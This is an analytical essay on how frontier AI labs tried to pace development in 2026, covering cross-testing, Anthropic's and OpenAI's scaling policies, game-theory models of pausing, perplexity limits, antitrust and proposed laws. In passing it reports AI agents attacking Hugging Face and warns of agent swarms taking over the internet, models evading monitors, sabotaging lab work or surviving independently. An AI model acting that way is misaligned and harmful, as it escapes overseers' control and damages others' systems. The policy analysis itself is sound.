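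This work is useful because a jailbreak that defeats one company's model may well defeat another's. But the Forum's update gave no figures and named no model that a member had changed or delayed. It also gave no example of one lab warning the others about a dangerous capability, the kind of sharing most relevant to slowing down. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) was still calling for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share.

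In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three labs were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies distilling their models. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Distillation is partly a safety problem, since the copies may lack safeguards, but it also takes customers from the labs, which gives them a commercial reason to cooperate against it. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would share information when doing so hurt their sales.

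### Attempts to arrange a second exchange

By late September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had not announced a second exchange, though they had discussed a more formal one. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests. That promise would presumably ease the fear of distillation.

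Accounts conflict about what happened to the deal. Mint and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described the talks as continuing. But they relied on a report from The Information whose headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, suggests that the talks had already ended. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting, but it fits The Information's headline.

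Ehsan suggested that liability might deter companies from cross-testing. If a lab releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, anyone the model harms can use the warning in court. Musk, who had proposed something similar, said "the liability in that case would be enormous". This liability gives a lab's lawyers a reason to oppose cross-testing, but it would also give the lab a reason to heed a rival's warning. A law requiring every lab to take part would remove the advantage of staying out.

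A lab can run some tests on a rival's public models without an agreement, as Anthropic did when it compared Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the three companies planned a broader arrangement, a joint standards body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

### Whether the exchange slowed the race

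Larsen and colleagues hoped in 2022 that labs would race less if they could see one another taking precautions. The exchange gave Anthropic some evidence of such precautions, since Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models were at least as well aligned as its own. But a test of a model already on sale can't show how careful its developer will be with the next one. Such a test also misses models that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The deal under discussion in 2026 didn't cover internal models either.

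The exchange probably improved the labs' tests more than their models. Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had shown it how to improve its own evaluations. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and harder to misuse than the models Anthropic had tested, but Anthropic's findings can't have had much influence on GPT-5, because OpenAI released it in early August, about a month after the testing ended. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.1, also improved on misuse and sycophancy, but it was already finished when the reports came out.

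There is no sign that either company slowed down because of what it learned from the tests. A year later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both were restricting or delaying some releases and that OpenAI had paused some work, but that neither was stopping. These precautions followed a series of security incidents, which explain them better than the tests do.

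Contacts between safety teams may still help in an emergency, when a lab that finds something alarming needs to warn its rivals quickly. Larsen and colleagues thought a delay would be most valuable in that kind of end-time situation. But fear of a careless rival is only one reason to race, and Zaremba expected the companies to keep competing while they worked together on safety.

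## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and what became of its promise to pause

A lab can also limit its own part in the race by promising to stop if its models become too dangerous to handle. Anthropic made such a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and withdrew the promise in February 2026.

Anthropic chose a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and tested its models as they improved. It promised that if a model reached the threshold, the company would go no further until the matching safeguards were in place.

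A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds when it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic effects. Anthropic's safeguards for this level, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that its models had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't shown that they had.

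People can accept an if-then rule even if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. A lab that thinks the danger is decades away expects to give up very little by adopting one.

### How the idea spread

ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, proposed responsible scaling policies in September 2023, the month Anthropic published the first one. ARC Evals wanted each developer to state which AI abilities it could handle safely with its existing protections, and at what point it would stop building more capable models until those protections improved.

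OpenAI followed in December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited others for publishing responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the commitments. California, New York and the EU have since required large developers by law to publish frameworks.

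### What version 3.0 changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the 2023 policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which applied whatever other labs did.

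Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strongest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them if its competitors don't.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It still requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

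- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

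That leaves out the case people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind or ahead. Anthropic can still choose to pause in that case, as it made explicit in version 3.1. In November 2026 it delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, though it said no particular safety risk had prompted the delay, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

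Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a report on its models' risks, published every three to six months, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. If it decides to go ahead mainly because its models add little to the danger that other labs' models already create, its board and a separate body of trustees must approve the risk report.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests turned out too ambiguous for that. Governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Some of the safeguards that later levels would need were probably more than any single company could achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

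Anthropic's main argument was that if a careful lab pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful lab can no longer do safety research on the best models. The world might end up less safe as a result.

Whether that is true depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful lab contributes 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and its rivals contribute 5, for a total of 6. A pause by the careful lab increases the total risk if it causes the rivals' share to rise to 7, but reduces it if their share rises only to 5.5. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of this effect. The argument also omits the possible value of a pause as a warning. If a leading company stopped despite serious harm to its own business, governments would have a strong reason to look at the evidence.

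In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was giving up a commitment that seemed binding, but he argued that it had never bound the company. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

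He is right about the text, and Anthropic had used its freedom to revise the policy before. The changelog shows that in October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It also added some thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research.

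But he also concedes a good deal in his reply. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to revise the promise. Only the embarrassment of a public withdrawal held Anthropic to its pledge, and that wasn't enough. Anthropic does deserve credit for withdrawing the pledge openly, and for doing so before it had a model it wanted to release that would have broken the pledge.

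Outsiders are left largely to trust the company's leaders. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei doesn't explain why Anthropic would notice this in time, or why it would then stop. He values the risk reports, which often reveal things that embarrass the labs, but thinks a reluctant company could game them, just as it could game an audit.

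### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had made its own commitments depend on competitors. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

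The two companies' rules differ most when a company doesn't know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it has evidence that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Labs usually know little about one another's unreleased models, so OpenAI's rule is stricter as written.

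OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also keeps a rule much like Anthropic's old pledge. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

That rule got its first test in 2026. OpenAI found that its unreleased model Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, and on 7 August it said it was pausing internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for its release. A threshold therefore seems to have helped stop work on a model at a leading lab, though only for weeks. The Hugging Face attack a month earlier had given OpenAI another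 reason to be careful, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributed.

The test also showed how much OpenAI leaves to its own judgment. OpenAI decides what counts as a sufficient safeguard, so it can end a halt by writing a standard and declaring the standard met. In August it said it was rewriting the whole framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By late November it had apparently not published the new version, which leaves the April 2025 text in force.

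### Two games about pausing

Whether a lab should pause alone, and whether it can expect others to join, depends on what each lab gains from continuing. Game theory has two simple models of this. In both, labs A and B each choose to pause or continue. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and each payoff combines everything that lab cares about, including profit, influence and safety.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each lab gains by continuing whatever the other does.

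| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

Better information about whether B will pause doesn't change A's best choice. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing. A's expected score is 3*p* if it pauses and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, if it continues. Continuing is better by 1 point at every value of *p*, even when A is certain that B will pause.

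In the *stag hunt*, each lab prefers to pause if the other does.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A can expect 4*p* from pausing and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from continuing, so it should pause if *p* is above one half. If A puts the chance at 40%, pausing is worth 1.6 and continuing 1.8, so A continues out of distrust. If evaluators inside B raise A's estimate to 70%, pausing is worth 2.8 and continuing 2.4, so A pauses without anyone forcing it to.

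Trust is harder to achieve with more competitors. Suppose A faces four competitors, each is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, and any one of them can spoil the pause by continuing. The chance that all four pause is only 41%, so A continues. Anthropic's second delay commitment has this difficulty because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor.

Labs in a prisoner's dilemma will pause only if somebody changes the payoffs. If a regulator imposes a 2-point penalty on any lab that continues, a lab that continues gets 2 if its rival pauses and −1 if its rival continues. Pausing is then better in both cases. A contract that penalises a lab only for continuing while the other pauses has a weaker effect. It lowers the payoff for cheating from 4 to 2, which turns the game into a stag hunt, where each lab will pause only if it believes the other will too.

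Fear of retaliation can also sustain a pause if the labs expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both pause until one cheats, after which neither pauses again. With the payoffs above, neither lab gains by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But if a lab believes the next model will decide the race, which is also when a pause would be most valuable, the threat won't deter it because it expects no later rounds.

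It isn't clear whether the labs are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Larsen and colleagues thought that much of the racing came from fear of careless rivals, which suggests a stag hunt. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors fits a stag hunt too, but a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promise, since it wouldn't have to act on it until every rival was careful. For ordinary products, the labs seem closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab gains customers when a rival stops selling new models. But if a lab's leaders think a model might escape their control, they have less to gain from continuing alone, and the game may become a stag hunt. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore partly replace a penalty for continuing.

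### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition also rewards careful labs, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and rivals can copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes. He admits to a tension in this strategy, since Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

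Staff and customers who prefer a careful lab raise its payoff for pausing in the prisoner's dilemma, but they must raise it by more than 1 point to change the lab's decision.

Several practices did spread. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled those in Anthropic's updated policy. Anthropic points out that some other companies now use classifiers, as it does, to block help with biological weapons. But hiring isn't the only possible explanation. OpenAI linked its first framework to voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023, before Anthropic's policy existed, and at Seoul the companies were responding to governments. Amodei gives no figures and doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice partly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice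 matters to recruits.

The promise to pause has a worse record. Other labs copied the wording, but OpenAI then made its requirements depend on what its rivals do, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge. This is probably because a pause would hurt a lab more than safeguards do. A lab loses few customers by refusing to help with bioweapons, and Anthropic found the burden of ASL-3 reasonable, but a lab that stops training for a year could lose its best customers and many of the researchers who came to work on the most advanced models. So the race to the top seems to work for safeguards that a company can adopt alone without serious losses, but not for a long pause.

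Mowshowitz has a more basic objection, which is that Anthropic has to keep building more powerful AI to stay influential, and this pushes its rivals to do the same. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he doesn't think its better practices justify speeding up AI development.

### What the thresholds need from research

These rules work only if somebody can tell when a model has reached the threshold. For biological weapons, Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, since answering questions about biology isn't the same as succeeding in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

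The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to pin down. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It has since revised the definition three times, in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4. One way to cross the current threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective computing power (three times the computing and methods three times as efficient), a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase. Under the July revision, if AI tools doubled the speed of research while a shortage of chips halved it, the threshold would not be crossed, because overall progress would be unchanged.

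OpenAI uses a different threshold. One of its signs that a model has reached the Critical level for self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If automation tripled the pace of progress, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's criterion, so two labs that kept their promises might not stop at the same time.

The other requirement is a safeguard that works. The old policy helped here, because Anthropic developed better classifiers to comply with it. Later, as part of its roadmap, Anthropic set out to build an automated method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It called this "a research problem" and finished in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

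These safeguards protect against dangerous users, and developing them takes machine-learning research but little alignment research. Protecting model weights from the most capable governments is mostly a security problem. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that describes this level of security as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

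Alignment research becomes essential when the danger comes from the model itself. Anthropic thinks that once AI systems have enough access and skill to sabotage a lab's work, the developer should have to make a strong case that they won't. At first, it can do this by showing that a model isn't capable enough. Later, it needs monitoring that a clever model can't evade and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive. Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests showed how hard such evidence is to get. A lab that kept the 2023 pledge might have to wait years for researchers to find that evidence. Under the current policy, Anthropic would have to wait only if it were clearly in the lead or if its competitors had already found such evidence.

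## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development jointly

A promise to pause is easier to keep if rivals pause too. During 2026, people at several frontier labs tried to bring this about. Most wanted pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development without stopping it.

In July, employees of the labs warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that automated AI research might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. The 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

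OpenAI soon slowed down for its own reasons. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused internal work on Astra. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, common safety standards and speed limits among labs in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents can behave. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

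On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and none of the signatories agreed to slow down.

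Two more proposals appeared on 30 November. Amodei published his second essay, which proposed five principles for a law, and announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. On 3 December the White House and the six companies set dates for parts of the Accord, according to CNA (2026).

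| | Done | Promised | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; published a measure of its progress | To keep publishing that measure | Limits that all labs accept |
| Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January; moved dozens of technical staff to safety work | To wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January; to move over 100 more staff | A law with five elements |
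| The six Accord companies | Signed the Accord | To hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | To consider turning the Accord's steps into law as the technology develops |

Each lab slowed down on its own. The companies' only joint agreement is the Accord, which covers internal controls rather than the speed of development.

### Perplexity as a common measure

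Before labs can agree on a limit, they need something to measure. Computing power is easy to count, but training methods keep improving, so a fixed cap on computing would allow a more capable model every year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

A language model first goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

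perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in the first position and 1/8 in the second. The product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

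OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A later model that scored about 0.76 began solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct token a probability of about 40% on average (a geometric mean) and the later model about 47%. What the models could do changed greatly with this small improvement.

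Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly come from better pretraining, and that nobody knows in advance which ones will appear. A hacking test can't detect an ability that nobody has thought to test for, but falling perplexity can at least show that something new is likely. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects more unexpected abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants labs to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve in monitoring their models before passing it.

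The measure covers only pretraining, a serious gap that Pachocki acknowledged. Much of a model's ability comes from later training and from reasoning at length before it answers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In roughly that period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 3 hours for GPT-5. A perplexity limit at GPT-5.2's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

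Comparing labs is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 12-character word. One splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into six tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/64. Dividing the total uncertainty (6 bits) by the length of the text (12 bytes) gives both models the same score, half a bit per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, has suggested that labs report this figure.

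Microsoft has already tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code, with OpenAI's permission, and published a score of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies divide text the same way. But a model trained on more code will do better on a test made of code, even if it is no better at anything else.

A limit on perplexity would also give labs a reason to score badly on the test, whereas they now gain prestige from scoring well. A lab could raise its perplexity, and so avoid having to stop, by leaving text like the test out of its training data. Labs would therefore need several secret tests on different subjects, as well as the other evaluations that Pachocki and Altman both want alongside perplexity.

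Finally, perplexity has a minimum, because some text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows what that minimum is. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects each small reduction in perplexity to bring a larger leap in ability as models approach the minimum. Limits spaced evenly in perplexity would then allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability. Altman and Brockman haven't said where even the first limit should be.

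Anthropic hasn't published its own scores. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure, but Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic says it prefers capability evaluations without naming a suitable one. He also thinks American securities law may prevent the company from publishing scores before 14 December, because it first sold shares to the public in November.

### What outsiders could check

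A lab that waits needs some assurance that its rivals are waiting too. OpenAI's leaders complain that they make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow similar standards.

Anthropic's delay shows how little the public can see. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see the day training starts. The best public evidence is the 26 October filing for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company told investors that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so even this critic believes that something was postponed.

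METR's team inside Anthropic could probably find out much more. Its members could confirm from internal records when training began. They could also measure the model's perplexity themselves on a sample of text they keep secret.

Anthropic's 14-day rule would be harder to check. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Records can show which tasks the model performed in that time, but not always what they were for. For example, the model might fix a bug in software that Anthropic uses both to train models and to test them. An evaluator would have to judge such cases, which takes some knowledge of machine learning.

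An undisclosed training run is the hardest thing to rule out. An evaluator who checks one model thoroughly can still miss another. METR's agreement with OpenAI, for example, covers only one large training run. Verifying a limit would require a complete list of the lab's computing resources and their uses, which no measure of a model's intelligence can replace.

### When competition law forbids a joint slowdown

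Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Mau had raised the same problem in 2022. Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing not to compete, and a agreement to release better products more slowly looks like an agreement of that kind.

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. A general appeal to safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous construction.

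European law explicitly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler had reported the arrangement and paid no fine. Labs would say they were holding back a danger, not a benefit to the public as the carmakers were. But the case shows that an agreement about how fast to improve a technology can be illegal even if nobody discusses prices.

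An agreement's antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to. If they develop a common safety test and each decides what to do with the result, the risk is probably low. If they agree that nobody will release a new model before March, they are restricting output, and customers could sue for three times their losses. A lab that slows down alone has made no agreement. But if it publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, a regulator might see the offer as an invitation to collude.

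The Accord probably doesn't solve this, because encouragement from officials, even from a president, doesn't by itself make an unlawful agreement lawful. Congress could pass an exemption that lets labs agree on capability thresholds, waiting periods and the start of large training runs, but not on prices, customers or wages. To prevent abuse, a government agency could approve each agreement, attend the meetings and end the exemption after a fixed time.

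The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor similar voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow them can cite this as a defence in antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Congress designed this mainly to increase supplies in an emergency, so using it to delay a technology would stretch that purpose.

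A simpler solution is a law that orders every lab to wait, because the labs then don't have to agree on anything. American companies can also lobby together for such a law without breaking competition law. These advantages are a strong argument for Amodei's approach over OpenAI's. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed between companies, give governments no specific role and don't say who would check compliance.

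### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five parts:

- Risk assessments: a company would assess its alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
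- Testing and audits: government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.
- A speed limit on self-improvement: a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
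- Pacing: regulators could stop a company from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds until its safety measures had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds. Amodei doesn't suggest any values.

The first three would mostly produce information, though regulators could act on the test results. The speed limit would slow development even if every test went well. It targets full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

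He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. This partly addresses the suspicion that Anthropic wants regulation to protect it from lawsuits.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic's own waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment, is much shorter than the one he wants by law. Competition explains much of the difference. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days after every new model, it could lose most or all of a lead of that size, whereas a law would impose the same wait on everyone.

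The difference matters a great deal if AI research becomes much faster, because a 14-day wait would barely limit runaway self-improvement. If each new model could build a better one almost instantly, a lab could still go through 26 generations in a year with a 14-day wait, compared with about six with a 60-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait.

The wait has less effect at a more ordinary pace of development. If a lab needs 120 days to produce each generation, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a 90-day wait by at most 75%. The actual delay would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

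The wait is meant to let people study a model before it helps design the next one. A single capability evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so 14 days leaves almost no time to investigate a surprising result, let alone correct it. METR spent 77 days checking Anthropic's claim in August that AI hadn't doubled the speed of the company's research. The legal proposal would allow time for an investigation of that length.

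In both versions, the wait begins when a company trains a model that is clearly better than its predecessors, so a company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too small to trigger it. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full waiting period.

### Google, Meta, xAI and China

A slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI won't achieve much if others take their place. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The contrast with the two labs that paused is smaller than it looks, because both were still selling products and Anthropic also released new models that autumn, including two on 9 November.

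Senior Google staff, including Anca Dragan, the vice-president for AI safety and alignment, signed the July statement, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They signed as individuals, so their signatures show that some influential insiders would support pacing but don't bind either company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a significant positive step" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), but praising audits is much easier for Meta than delaying a model would be.

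The Accord doesn't give the six companies a common standard of safety. Each can choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. This is probably the Accord's most useful contribution to pacing, because even a lab that is reluctant to slow down will take part in the discussions.

The joint attempt does not include Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the leading US labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait set the US labs back a full 90 days, two such waits would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a year's. The actual loss would be smaller, because research continues during a wait and Chinese labs that copy American models would have fewer new ones to copy. But repeated waiting would still reduce the lead unless Chinese developers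 waited too.

Amodei therefore wants to combine negotiations with tighter export controls on AI chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres abroad. This is a sensible way to protect the time a slowdown would use, but it may make an agreement harder to reach, because Chinese officials have little reason to accept a slowdown if they think it is meant to keep them behind.

In September the US and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That could help if a model escaped or attacked systems in both countries, but it places no limit on development. A limit would require each government to check what the other's data centres are doing. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

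Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and that the US has room to take reasonable precautions. The people who worry most about China would reply that a mistake about the lead might be irreversible. That reply has little force for someone who expects any lab that builds powerful AI to lose control of it, because it would then matter little which country built it first.

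### Self-interest, weak rules and the case for a ban

*Same Song, New Ticker* suggests that Anthropic's caution is good marketing. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The essay presented a delay as leadership on safety, but in October the company had listed that delay among the risks to investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out, though index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may not have been the cause.

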